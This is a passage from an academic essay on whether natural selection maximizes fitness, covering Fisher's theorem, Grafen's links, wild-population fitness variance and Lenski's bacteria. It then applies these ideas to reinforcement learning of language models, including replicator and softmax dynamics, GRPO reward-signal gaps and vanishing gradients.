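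Defenders of MAX-B have often cited the fundamental theorem that the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1930. It equates the rate of increase in mean fitness with the additive genetic variance in fitness, roughly the part of the variation in fitness that comes from genes whose effects add up. A variance cannot be negative, so the theorem seems to rule out any fall in mean fitness. Grafen (2019), in *Should we ask for more than consistency of Darwinism with Mendelism?*, regards the theorem as Fisher's own formal Darwinism project.

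On the modern interpretation, due to George Price, the theorem describes only the part of the change that would occur if each allele's average effect on fitness stayed the same. When half of the hunting animals cooperate, cooperators average 1.5 offspring and cheats 2.5, for a mean of 2. Cooperators' share of the next generation is therefore 0.375. If the two types still averaged 1.5 and 2.5, the mean would now be 2.125. The gain of 0.125 is exactly the variance (0.25) divided by the old mean (2), as the theorem requires. But both types now meet fewer cooperators, so their averages fall and the actual mean is 1.75.

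Okasha and Paternotte find that Fisher's theorem and Grafen's links both fail, for similar reasons, to show that selection leads to optimization. But they credit Fisher's theorem, unlike Grafen's links, with at least identifying the condition under which mean fitness would rise, which is that the average effects stay constant.

### Favoured at every step

Grafen could dismiss most of the last few paragraphs because his project concerns individuals, not population means. Cycles are a harder problem for him. Suppose a species has three types, Rock, Paper and Scissors, which breed true and meet at random. Each individual leaves 2 offspring, plus one if it meets the type it beats and minus one if it meets the type that beats it. When 90 per cent of the population is Rock and the rest is evenly divided, Paper averages 2.85 offspring, Rock 2 and Scissors 1.15, so Paper spreads. Once Paper is common,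 Scissors has the advantage, and once Scissors is common, Rock does.

Every gene that spreads in this population spreads because selection favours it, and Link 3 gives each change correctly if we count the current mix of types as part of the environment. But these changes don't add up to any improvement. Average reproductive success stays at 2 because winners gain only what losers lose, and the Rock individuals that return at the end of a cycle are no better than the ones that Paper displaced. Sinervo and Lively, in *The rock-paper-scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies*, applied a model of this kind to a real mating system with three types of male.

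MAX-D can be true only if cases like this are the exception. Birch points out that the links are no evidence either way, because they hold whether or not improvements build up.

### The streetcar reply

Many biologists would respond to the sickle-cell case by saying that evolution needs more time. The biologist Peter Hammerstein developed this idea into a theory in *Darwinian adaptation, population genetics and the streetcar theory of evolution* (1996), which compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. The temporary stops depend on genetic detail, while the final stop depends mainly on which phenotypes selection favours.

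Hammerstein's models allow several genes to interact, as Moran's did, and allow an individual's success to depend on what others do. Geneticists usually test stability by asking whether a population returns to its earlier gene frequencies after a disturbance. Hammerstein also asks whether it would withstand all the mutant alleles expected in the long run. He shows that a state stable in this stronger sense is a fitness maximum or a Nash equilibrium at the level of phenotypes.

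The sickle-cell equilibrium passes the usual test but fails Hammerstein's, because a new allele could displace it. Such an allele might protect all its carriers against malaria and give none of them anaemia. Their survival rate would be 1, compared with a population average of 0.911, so at first the allele would become about 10 per cent more common each generation. It would keep spreading until everyone was resistant, and the suboptimal equilibrium would have been only temporary.

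Whether a real population gets that far depends on how soon a suitable mutation appears. If one birth in a hundred million carried it and there were 100,000 births per generation, it would appear about once in a thousand generations, and chance would eliminate most new copies while they were still rare. Malaria might disappear from the region before the mutation spread. The theorists Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, whose results resemble Hammerstein's, therefore predict optimal outcomes only if selection on the trait "remains invariant during the slow process of transitions between genetic equilibria". They expect populations in a newly colonized habitat to be near a short-term equilibrium that would not last.

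So the streetcar theory supports a long-term version of MAX-C but not MAX-D. It describes the final stop but doesn't guarantee that populations reach it. It also supports much of the sceptics' case, because it implies that selection can't be relied on to optimize anything unless mutation removes the obstacles.

Some of the obstacles aren't genetic. In the Rock, Paper and Scissors population, an equal mix of the three types would be a Nash equilibrium, but a population that strays from this mix circles around it without returning. Inheritance doesn't cause this, so a mutation that improved the genetics wouldn't prevent it. Okasha and Paternotte note more generally that selection need not bring a population to an evolutionarily stable strategy (one that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone uses it), even in models that leave out genetic constraints.

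### Why Grafen cannot borrow it

Birch objects to adding the streetcar reply to Grafen's theorems, because Grafen's proofs assume there is no mutation. The reply would be that the sickle-cell population was never at a true equilibrium, since it has scope and potential for selection, and that some mutant will eventually move it on. But without mutation, the allele that confers resistance without anaemia never arises, so the mixed population stays where it is for ever and is no less stable than a population in which everyone is optimal.

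The definition of potential uses an imaginary mutant, but the population will improve only if a real one appears. Adding mutation to the framework would make the conclusion depend on mutation rates and on how long the environment stays constant, as Hammerstein's conclusion does.

In *Fitness maximization*, a companion to the longer paper, Birch is more sympathetic. He had described the lack of mutation as a limitation, but he now suspects that Grafen left mutation out deliberately, to prove links that don't rely on assumptions about it. On this reading, Grafen and Hammerstein have each constructed a special concept of equilibrium that excludes states like the sickle-cell one, and MAX-C is true if we use Grafen's concept. However, a population made up entirely of heterozygotes is then also at equilibrium, although half of its offspring will have a different phenotype. Whether evolution reliably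 tends to reach equilibria of this kind also remains an open question.

### The dispute over exceptional cases

In *The formal darwinism project in outline*, Grafen (2014) argues that concepts from dynamical systems theory do not capture what biologists mean by fitness maximization. A Lyapunov function, for example, is a quantity that moves in only one direction as a system changes, so mathematicians can use it to work out where the system will settle. Moran showed that mean fitness is not such a quantity, but Grafen's claim was never about mean fitness.

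This is a fair answer to Moran, but Grafen also says something about what populations will be like. He writes that the links create "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization", which only particular kinds of circumstances would upset. He treats cases such as heterozygote advantage as exceptions, though he admits that the way the links hold in them seems to contain "an element of evasion". This expectation is a claim about where selection leads, and Grafen has just declined to describe fitness maximization in those terms.

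In their commentary, Okasha and Paternotte ask what justifies Grafen in calling these cases exceptional. Interactions between different genes and between the two copies of one gene are common, so biologists can't simply assume that their effect on fitness is negligible. If the evidence that such cases are rare is the success of research that assumes maximization, then biologists would have the same grounds for Grafen's expectation without his proofs of the links.

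I think Okasha and Paternotte have the better of this exchange.

### Principles with conditions attached

Sceptics usually argue that selection maximizes fitness only under special conditions, which natural populations seldom meet, so we should not expect to find fitness maximized very often. Birch suggests also reasoning backwards from some traits that biologists know come close to maximizing fitness among the feasible alternatives. If selection produced those traits, the special conditions probably held, at least approximately, while they were evolving.

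He therefore proposes that theorists stop searching for a universal principle and look for conditional ones. They would start with a particular optimization programme and ask under what conditions selection would reliably produce organisms that solve it. These conditions might include who mates with whom, how individuals interact, how often mutations occur, and how easily the genetic basis of the trait can change.

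Suppose we change the survival rates in the sickle-cell model to 1 for AA, 0.95 for AS and 0.9 for SS, and assume random mating and constant rates. The A allele now does better than the S allele at every frequency, so in a large population A spreads until no S remains, and every individual has the best phenotype. The principle would be that selection on a single gene with two alleles makes everyone optimal if survival rates are fixed and heterozygotes survive at a rate between those of the two homozygotes. The last condition does not hold for real sickle-cell anaemia.

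A biologist who finds that a trait is close to optimal can use a principle of this kind to hypothesize, for example, that the trait's genetic basis was simple or that mutation had time to rearrange it, and then test this against evidence about the species. Behavioural ecologists rarely have the genetic data to do this, so they usually bet that they can ignore the genetics. Grafen named this bet the phenotypic gambit in 1984. Birch thinks it is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses, since it has led to many credible ones, but he would not count them as knowledge until someone has worked out the trait's genetics and checked that selection could have produced it.

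## How far living populations are from exhausting selectable variation

Behavioural ecologists who ignore a trait's genetics do so partly because they assume that selection has had long enough to spread the better variants and remove the worse ones. For similar reasons, biologists long expected wild populations to have almost no heritable variation in fitness left. McFarlane, Gorrell and colleagues (2014), in *Very low levels of direct additive genetic variance in fitness*, found little of it in a population of red squirrels. But later estimates from other species are often much higher. Fisher's fundamental theorem is the standard way to interpret these estimates.

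### What the variance measures

The theorem concerns the additive genetic variance in fitness, which we can calculate for the sickle-cell population that began with only heterozygotes. In its second generation, the A and S alleles were equally common. Averaged over all copies of each allele, the survival rate was 0.95 for A and 0.6 for S, and the population mean was 0.775. Each A allele therefore counts as +0.175 and each S allele as −0.175, their differences from the mean. Summing an individual's two alleles gives +0.35 for AA, 0 for AS and −0.35 for SS. The variance of these sums across the population is 0.061.

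The theorem's modern reading is that this variance divided by mean fitness gives the partial change in mean fitness, with each allele's average effect held constant. Here it is 0.061 / 0.775 = 0.079. Mean survival rose by only 0.068 because A's advantage shrinks as A becomes more common. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* describes Fisher's view that selection directly causes the changes in gene frequencies, while a changed context causes the changes in average effects.

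Most mathematical population geneticists accept the theorem on this reading but doubt that the partial change matters much biologically. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, replies that anyone who wants to show that selection is an improving process must isolate its contribution, and that Fisher's critics have not proposed another way to do it.

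Fisher never claimed that mean fitness always rises. Ten pages after the theorem, he subtracted one term for the deterioration of the environment and another for crowding. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* counts both mutation and changes in how genes affect fitness as part of this deterioration.

In Grafen's model, the additive genetic variance in fitness depends on a trait's genetic variance and the strength of selection as well as on the population's distance from its optimum, so the variance alone doesn't measure that distance. Fitness in the model is an individual's birth rate minus its death rate, and it falls with the square of the distance between a trait, such as body size, and the trait's optimum. If the population's average is a distance b from the optimum and the trait has genetic variance V, the additive genetic variance in fitness is b²V/τ⁴, where a larger τ means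 weaker selection. The table uses τ² = 10.

| Distance from optimum | Genetic variance in the trait | Additive genetic variance in fitness | Growth rate lost to the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The first two populations have the same variance in fitness, although the second is twice as far from its optimum and loses four times as much growth. The third loses as much growth as the second, but selection cannot improve it until new variation arises. The variance in fitness depends on both the amount of selectable variation and how much improvement is possible.

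The additive variance in fitness can also be zero in a population whose members differ in fitness. At the sickle-cell equilibrium, it is zero because the two alleles do equally well on average, but the three genotypes still differ in survival.

A large variance also doesn't have to shrink over time. In Grafen's model, if the optimum moves at a steady speed and mutation keeps supplying variation, the population eventually follows the optimum at a constant distance. Selection then raises mean fitness exactly as fast as the moving optimum lowers it. If the optimum moved twice as fast, the population would trail it by twice the distance. The American Society of Naturalists, summarizing a 2024 paper by Engen and Sæther, reports that mutation, chance changes in gene frequency and fluctuating environments can all sustain additive variance in fitness in populations that show no overall change.

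### Nineteen populations of birds and mammals

The largest set of estimates comes from *Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals* (Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues, 2022), which combined long-term studies of 19 wild populations from 15 species, including great tits, red deer, meerkats and spotted hyenas. Field workers had followed these populations for 11 to 63 years and recorded the lifetime number of offspring for 249,430 individuals, including the many that died young.

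Bonnet and colleagues also knew how most of the animals were related. They used a statistical model to test whether closer relatives have more similar reproductive success, after allowing for other causes of similarity, such as a shared mother or birth year. The model also allows for the lopsided distribution of reproductive success, in which most animals leave few or no offspring and a few leave many. Earlier studies had mostly used methods that assume a bell curve.

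The estimates are of additive variance in relative fitness. Because mean relative fitness is 1, this variance equals the proportional rise in mean fitness that the theorem attributes to selection. The estimates ranged from 0.003 to 0.497, with a median of 0.100. The average across populations was 0.185 (95 per cent credible interval 0.088 to 0.303), about twice the average of previous estimates. About half of the populations showed clear evidence of some additive variance.

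Taken at face value, the median means that selection tends to raise mean fitness by 10 per cent per generation. If nothing opposed this, mean fitness would be 2.6 times as high after ten generations, and the population would grow extremely fast. None of the 19 populations did. Bonnet and colleagues infer that mutation, immigration or environmental change cancelled the gains.

Some of the estimates may also be too high. Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis (2022), in *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird*, studied about 6,000 common terns over 28 years and estimated additive variance in lifetime fitness as effectively zero, but with great uncertainty. This variance is hard to detect because inherited differences account for only a small part of the variation in reproductive success, about 3 per cent on average in the 19 populations. Most of the rest came from luck and circumstances.

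Even so, the inherited differences are not small. A variance of 0.1 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.32, so an animal one standard deviation above average in inherited fitness would be expected to have about 32 per cent more offspring than the average animal.

### Watching the gains disappear

Bonnet and colleagues inferred the opposing forces from the absence of expected population growth. Shaw, Geyer and colleagues (2026), in *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field*, measured selection and environmental change separately in partridge pea, an annual plant of the North American grasslands. They made controlled crosses within three populations and sowed the seeds near the sites where the parent plants grew. The following year they sowed the offspring of those plants alongside more of the original seeds. Because both batches faced the same weather, the researchers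 could separate the effect of selection from that of a different year.

Selection within a generation raised mean fitness in every cohort, and the rise was statistically significant in all but one. The gains were generally well below the theorem's predictions, and differences between years usually affected fitness more than selection did. At the Iowa site in 2016, plants produced an average of 3.64 seeds per seed sown. Weighting each family by its success raised the expected average to 4.12. But in 2017, the fresh batch of original seeds averaged 1.08, and the offspring of the 2016 plants averaged 0.41.

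Shaw and colleagues say such discrepancies arise partly because many families that did well in one year did poorly in the next. Selection in 2016 favoured plants suited to that year's conditions. As in Rock, Paper, Scissors, each change can be an improvement when it happens without the changes adding up to an overall improvement. In other cases, though, mean fitness in a bad year would have been even lower without the genetic gains.

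### Sixty thousand generations in a flask

The environment changes much less in microbiologist Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment. Twelve populations of *E. coli* bacteria, descended from one ancestor, live in flasks of dilute glucose. Every day, researchers transfer one hundredth of each culture to fresh medium, where the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations before the next transfer. Every 500 generations, they freeze samples, which they can later revive and grow in competition with other strains. They measure fitness as the ratio of the two competitors' growth rates, so a population with a fitness of 1.5 doubles three times while its ancestor doubles twice.

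In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. In both, w is fitness relative to the ancestor, t is the number of generations, and improvement slows down over time. The first curve levels off at a ceiling of about 1.70, while the second, a power law, has no ceiling:

w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431)

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

| Generation | Curve with a ceiling | Power law |
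|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 (extrapolated) | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The power law fitted better. It also predicted later fitness accurately when the researchers fitted it to only the earlier data, such as the first 20,000 generations, whereas the other curve consistently predicted too little improvement.

Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested both curves on another 10,000 generations. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with samples from nine of the populations, leaving out two that no longer formed countable colonies and one that had evolved to consume citrate. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, average fitness rose by 5.1 per cent. The power law had predicted a rise of 3.9 per cent, and the curve with a ceiling had predicted 1.3 per cent. All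 nine populations improved in both halves of the period, and the average gain was no smaller in the second half than in the first.

This is good evidence against a ceiling near 1.70, but the same data could be consistent with a much higher one. Lenski and colleagues say that adaptation can continue indefinitely "or at least for a long time". The result is also based on one measure of fitness, the advantage per generation. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, show that this measure can rank mutants differently from the advantage per day of growth.

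A population's rate of adaptation doesn't show how much further it can improve. The bacteria now improve slowly, but no limit is in sight. Under the power law, the next 10 per cent improvement after generation 60,000 would take about 100,000 generations, or more than forty years. In the wild populations, the estimated pace of selection is fast, but this doesn't show that they have far to go, because a population that follows a moving optimum closely can have the same variance as one that lags well behind.

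One of the nine bacterial populations illustrates the difference between distance and pace. It had the lowest fitness at generation 40,000 and gained the least over the next 20,000 generations, even though beneficial mutations in this experiment tend to help more when fitness is lower. Lenski and colleagues conclude that its earlier mutations left it with fewer or smaller opportunities to improve.

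### The phenotypic gambit

Biologists still use models in which animals behave optimally, even though variation in fitness is persistent. They usually justify this by the phenotypic gambit. They pretend that the trait has the simplest possible genetics, with one gene, a separate allele for each strategy, and offspring that copy their parent's strategy. They also suppose that mutation has given every strategy a chance to spread. They then work out which strategy would resist invasion by the others.

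Sex ratios are the classic application. In some parasitic wasps, several females lay their eggs on one host, and the young mate with each other before the daughters fly off. If a mother produces many sons, they compete with one another for mates. Suppose two mothers lay 20 eggs each, and each produces 5 sons and 15 daughters. Each mother's sons mate with half of the 30 daughters on the host, so her own daughters plus her sons' mates total 15 + 15 = 30. If one mother switches to 10 sons and 10 daughters, her sons get two thirds of the matings, but there are only 25 daughters on the host, and her total falls to 26.7. Switching to 2 sons and 18 daughters lowers it to 27.4.

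More generally, if n mothers share a host, the best proportion of sons is (n − 1)/2n. This is a quarter for two mothers and three eighths for four, and it approaches a half as n grows. A mother alone on a host should produce only enough sons to mate with her daughters. W. D. Hamilton published this prediction in 1967. Wasps' unusual system of inheritance changes the exact figures slightly, but females of several species do produce a larger proportion of sons when more of them share a host.

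The prediction uses no information about which genes affect the sex ratio, and its success suggests that those genes have not prevented selection from producing the predicted ratios. But sex ratios are a favourable case for the gambit, because biologists can work out the fitness of each ratio almost entirely by counting matings. For most traits, they have to estimate how the trait helps and harms fitness, and they can't easily tell whether a poor fit comes from the genetics or from a mistake in the model. So we can't infer from the success with sex ratios what share of traits are close to optimal.

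The model's feasible set contains only different proportions of sons, so a female wasp who chooses the best proportion isn't necessarily an optimal organism. She might still lay too few eggs, search for hosts inefficiently or have poor resistance to disease.

### What remaining variation rules out

The variation that remains in wild animals is evidence that selection has not made every individual optimal, which is a narrower claim than that selection has not maximized anything. If every individual were optimal, all would have the same expected fitness, as in Grafen's Link 1. Where individuals inherit different expected fitness, some must therefore fall short of the optimum, provided that the feasible set includes the phenotypes of the fitter ones. In populations near the median of Bonnet and colleagues' estimates, the differences are also too large for every animal to be nearly optimal.

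The inference fails for single traits because the additive variance in fitness combines the effects of every trait that matters to survival and reproduction. In Grafen's model, a trait whose average is at its optimum contributes nothing to this variance, so a population could have a high total because of its susceptibility to a new disease even if its sex ratio was optimal. Bonnet and colleagues suggest that the total may come from many traits that are each changing too slowly for researchers to detect.

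The sex ratio is therefore a problem for the third premise of the argument about trained models. Under that premise, something counts as a maximizer only if the process that made it reached a limit where selection would favour no variant. But a female wasp's sex ratio can be close to the best available even if selection on wasps as a whole has not reached such a limit. The premise is more plausible if it concerns whole organisms and requires exact optimality.

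Some biologists make a still weaker claim. *The purpose of adaptation* argues that Fisher's theorem supports the view that organisms will appear to have the purpose of maximizing their fitness, whether or not they achieve it perfectly. Remaining variation is therefore compatible with this claim. But the claim doesn't establish how close any organism comes to the maximum, so biologists still have to find that out one trait at a time.

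## Selection's two conditions applied to training

Biologists have to estimate fitness from records of births and deaths, and they rarely know which phenotypes are possible. In reinforcement learning, developers choose the reward, so in simple cases we can calculate how fast training raises it and how far it remains below its maximum. This lets us check directly for Grafen's two conditions, scope and potential. Scope exists when the variants present differ in success, and potential exists when some available option would do better.

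### Reward in place of fitness

Suppose a model can give one of several outputs to a prompt. Its policy gives output a the probability π(a), and that output earns the reward r(a). The mean reward is r̄ = Σ π(a)r(a). Evolutionary game theorists use the replicator equation to describe a population whose members multiply according to their payoffs. Applied to outputs, it is

dπ(a)/dt = π(a)[r(a) − r̄]

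An output that earns more than the average becomes more probable, and one that earns less becomes rarer. The mean reward therefore changes at the rate

dr̄/dt = Σ r(a) dπ(a)/dt = Σ π(a)r(a)[r(a) − r̄]

The differences r(a) − r̄ average to zero, so we can subtract r̄ from the r(a) outside the bracket without changing the sum:

dr̄/dt = Σ π(a)[r(a) − r̄]²

The right-hand side is the variance of the reward. The equation is Fisher's theorem for the simplest kind of population, where types breed true and payoffs stay fixed, so the partial change that Fisher described is the whole change.

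Language models don't adjust these probabilities directly. The network computes a score called a logit, y(a), for each option, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = e^y(a) / Σ e^y(b)

(A real model does this for each token in turn, but one choice is enough here.) The ordinary policy gradient moves each logit at a speed equal to the slope of the mean reward with respect to that logit. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, derive this slope and compare the two rules:

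- softmax policy gradient: dy(a)/dt = π(a)[r(a) − r̄]
- replicator equation: dy(a)/dt = r(a) − r̄

To find how fast the mean reward rises, we multiply each logit's slope by its speed and add up the products. The slope is π(a)[r(a) − r̄] in both cases. With the replicator's speeds we get the variance again, but with the softmax speeds we get

dr̄/dt = Σ π(a)²[r(a) − r̄]²

The softmax rule squares the probabilities, so rare outputs count for much less. The table applies both rules to three policies that choose among outputs worth 0, 0.5 and 1.

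| Probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 | Mean reward | Rate of increase, replicator | Rate of increase, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| 0.005, 0.005, 0.99 | 0.9925 | 0.006 | 0.00009 |

The first two policies earn the same reward and have the same room for improvement, but the second improves 25 times more slowly under the replicator equation and over 600 times more slowly under the softmax rule. The last two improve at similar rates, although one earns half the attainable reward and the other nearly all of it. A slow rise in reward is therefore poor evidence that a policy already earns most of the attainable reward.

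### Slow but not stuck

For the second policy, the best output overtakes the middling one after about 9 units of time under the replicator equation and about 140 under the softmax rule. The softmax rule takes longer because it increases the best output's probability quickly only once that output is common.

Hennes and colleagues show how much this can matter when the reward changes. In their example, a learner wins a point by matching the coin of an opponent who plays heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time of the switch, the softmax learner rarely plays tails, so its probability of playing tails rises slowly. The learner does much worse if the game has a third action that always loses, because its shortfall against the best fixed choice then grows in proportion to the length of the game. A discrete-time version of the replicator equation has a constant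 shortfall, however long the game.

The replicator is fast, but its updates are noisier than softmax updates when a learner has to sample outputs instead of seeing every reward. To keep the average update correct, the learner must divide each sampled output's contribution by that output's probability, so an output with a probability of 0.01 would have its contribution multiplied by 100 when it appeared. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, point out that this correction cancels in the softmax update but not in the replicator-style one.

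In the long run, both rules favour the best outputs. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, study a mixture of fixed policies whose shares follow the softmax rule. The algebra is the same, with policies in place of outputs. They prove that the share of every inferior policy tends to zero. They also show that if two policies are equally good but start with different shares, the ratio of the larger share to the smaller grows, whereas under the replicator equation it would stay the same. They recover the replicator equation exactly with the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the logits.

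Softmax never gives an output a probability of exactly zero. If the outputs differ in reward, some variance in reward therefore always remains, and the mean reward stays below its maximum at every finite time. This means a softmax policy that follows exact gradients can never reach the situation in Grafen's Link 2, where all variants do equally well but a better option exists. It can come very close, as the second policy in the table does, but in this simple model it would still converge on the best output if training continued.

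### Groups with equal rewards

Real training uses samples, and a sample can lack variation even if the policy doesn't. This is easy to see in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) credits GRPO to Shao and colleagues (2024) and notes that it was used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

For each prompt, the model generates a group of answers, and a checker or another model scores them. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO judges each answer only against the others in its group. Each answer's advantage is

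advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. Suppose correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and two answers out of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one were correct, its advantage would be 2.65.

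If all eight answers earn the same reward, the formula gives zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the standard practice of setting the advantages to zero, so the group produces no reward signal. This happens whether the answers are all right or all wrong.

If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers with probability

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

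| Success rate | Chance of a signal, groups of 8 | Chance of a signal, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 50% | 99.2% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A model that nearly always fails is as likely to produce a signal as one that nearly always succeeds. At a success rate of 1 per cent, more than nine groups in ten contain no variation, even though the model is missing 99 per cent of the reward. Those groups show no scope because they are small, and groups of 64 would show it far more often. A growing share of groups without a signal may therefore mean that the model is mastering its prompts or that it is consistently failing on them.

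A model can still change without a reward signal. *ExTra* (2026) proves that a group of answers with equal rewards contributes nothing to the reward part of GRPO's gradient, but GRPO often includes a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model, and that penalty still applies. Updates from other prompts can also change the model's answers to a given prompt, because they adjust the same weights.

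A signal doesn't guarantee success either. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counts how often different prompts contributed to training with groups of eight. The hard prompts that the model failed to learn contributed on an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 3.13 for learnable prompts and 5.26 for easy ones. The average factor from dividing by the standard deviation was about 17 per cent larger for these hard prompts than for easy ones, so their updates were not scaled down. A total absence of signal therefore can't explain why the model failed to learn them.

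### Vanishing gradients

Larger groups can't fully solve the problem, because sampling isn't its only cause. More basically, the softmax rule itself limits the gradient when a model's outputs for a prompt earn similar rewards. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves for language models in general that, on any prompt, the gradient of the expected reward is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the reward to the two-thirds power. The constant depends on the length of the output and on how sensitive the network's logits are to its weights. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, this limit falls by a factor of 100. The limit does not depend on the expected reward, so the gradient can be tiny whether the model is doing well or badly.

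Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many prompts had low rewards that hardly varied. One of the three consists of questions about passages of text. The pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering, so nearly everything it was likely to write earned the same low reward. Reinforcement learning brought the average training reward on this dataset to only 0.10. When the researchers first trained the model on examples of good answers, the reward reached 0.54.

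Poor sampling could have caused this, so they also built image and text classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly. They first trained each network to spread its guesses evenly over several labels for each example. They then rewarded a single label, which for some examples was not one of the original labels. On those examples, reinforcement learning did not reach a high reward in a reasonable time, even with exact gradients. Supervised training on the same labels quickly reached the maximum reward.

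The factor π(a) explains the contrast. Supervised training lowers the loss −ln π(correct), which pushes the correct label's logit up at a rate of 1 − π(correct), so the push is strongest when the model gives that label a low probability. In the reinforcement learning rule, the push is multiplied by the label's own probability, so it is weakest at the start, when that probability is lowest. For a simplified linear model with initial standard deviation s, Razin and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning takes time at least proportional to 1/s², while supervised training takes time at most proportional to ln(1/s). If s is 0.01, 1/s² is 10,000 and ln(1/s) is about 4.6.

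In the question-answering task, neither raising the learning rate nor two common ways of making the model's outputs more varied helped. A higher learning rate enlarges the updates from every prompt, so prompts with tiny gradients still contribute a negligible share. Supervised training before reinforcement learning worked much better. After supervised training on 1 per cent of the labelled examples for 40 per cent of the usual steps, reinforcement learning reached 96 per cent of the reward it reached after full supervised training.

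These experiments used old, very small models, and none of the rewards came from human feedback, so they don't show how common the problem is in current systems. GRPO also offsets part of the problem by dividing by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges the advantage of a rare success, but only if the sample contains one.

### Restoring the signal

Groups with equal rewards matter in practice because generating them takes a lot of compute and teaches the model nothing. Dynamic sampling, part of a method called DAPO, generates answers to more prompts than it needs and discards every prompt whose answers all earned the same reward. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) criticizes this approach because it still uses all the compute needed to generate the discarded answers. The paper's method estimates each prompt's difficulty in advance, updates the estimates during training,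 and generates answers only for prompts with an intermediate predicted success rate.

Intermediate prompts are a sensible choice for learning quickly. With right-or-wrong rewards, the reward variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that GRPO's gradient is largest where this variance peaks, at a success rate of 50 per cent. But a filter that favours high variance treats a prompt the model almost always fails like one it has almost mastered, so it often directs training away from the prompts with the most room for improvement.

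Other methods try to learn from the groups that a filter would discard. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes one, RL-ZVP, which assigns nonzero advantages even when all the answers in a group earned the same reward. It bases them on how uncertain the model was about each token, so the learning signal does not come from differences in reward.

A change in what earns reward can also create scope where there was none. The psychologist Geoffrey Hinton and the engineer Steven Nowlan showed this in a model of evolution, which the biologist Steven Frank simplifies as follows. Each organism inherits a string of 20 bits. One of the roughly one million possible strings has high fitness, and all the others are equally poor. A small random population will almost certainly contain only poor strings, so selection has nothing to act on. This changes if each organism can try random changes to its string during its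 lifetime and has more offspring if it hits the target, even though it passes on only the string it inherited. Strings close to the target are more likely to reach it, so they now leave more offspring on average than other poor strings, and selection can move the population towards the target step by step.

### Training without a population

So far, the population has been the outputs of one model. Supervised training has no competing outputs, because the data specify the right answer. Both kinds of training also usually have only one set of weights, which each step replaces with a slightly different one.

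The loss of the single-weight network from the first section has a shallow valley at w = −1 and a deep one at w = 2. If there were a hundred copies of the network, all with a weight of 1, selection among them could achieve nothing because they are identical. Gradient descent would move every copy towards 2, because the loss slopes down in that direction. It doesn't require any copy to already have a slightly better weight, such as 1.1.

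Now suppose fifty copies are at −1 and fifty are at 2. Gradient descent doesn't require variation among the copies, but it does require a slope, and the slope is zero at both places, so it would leave all of them where they are. Selection requires only variation, so it would replace the copies at −1, where the loss is 27, with copies of those at 2, where the loss is 0.

Scope therefore has no useful counterpart for a single set of weights, because it is always absent, even when training is making rapid progress. Potential corresponds to whether any other available weights would give a lower loss, but a zero gradient is a much weaker condition than the absence of potential. It means only that, to a first approximation, a very small change in the weights would leave the loss unchanged. The slope is zero even at w = 0, on top of the ridge between the valleys, where moving the weight by 0.1 in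 either direction lowers the loss by about 0.12. Grafen's condition would require that no weight in the feasible set give a lower loss. If the set contains every weight, that is true only at w = 2.

Training also avoids the genetic obstacles in the sickle-cell and two-gene examples. In ordinary training, each step starts from the complete set of weights that the previous step produced. Training has no equivalent of Mendelian segregation, which separates a parent's two alleles, or of recombination, which breaks up combinations of genes.

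Gradient methods have a guarantee that selection lacks. If the objective is fixed, the gradient is exact and the steps are small enough, mean reward changes at a rate equal to the sum of its squared slopes, so it can't fall. Moran showed that mean fitness can fall under selection when two genes interact. Real training steps are noisy and finite, so reward can also fall for a while, but training has no inheritance step that breaks up good combinations of weights. Biological cases in which selection stops short of a maximum for genetic reasons are therefore weak evidence that training will do so too.

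The guarantee covers only the direction of change, so a run can still end in the shallow valley. It also no longer holds if the reward depends on other learners that are changing too. When Hennes and colleagues applied the replicator equation and the softmax rule to two players of Rock, Paper, Scissors, both rules made the players' strategies circle the equilibrium, as the evolving population with the same three types did.

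### A common formalism

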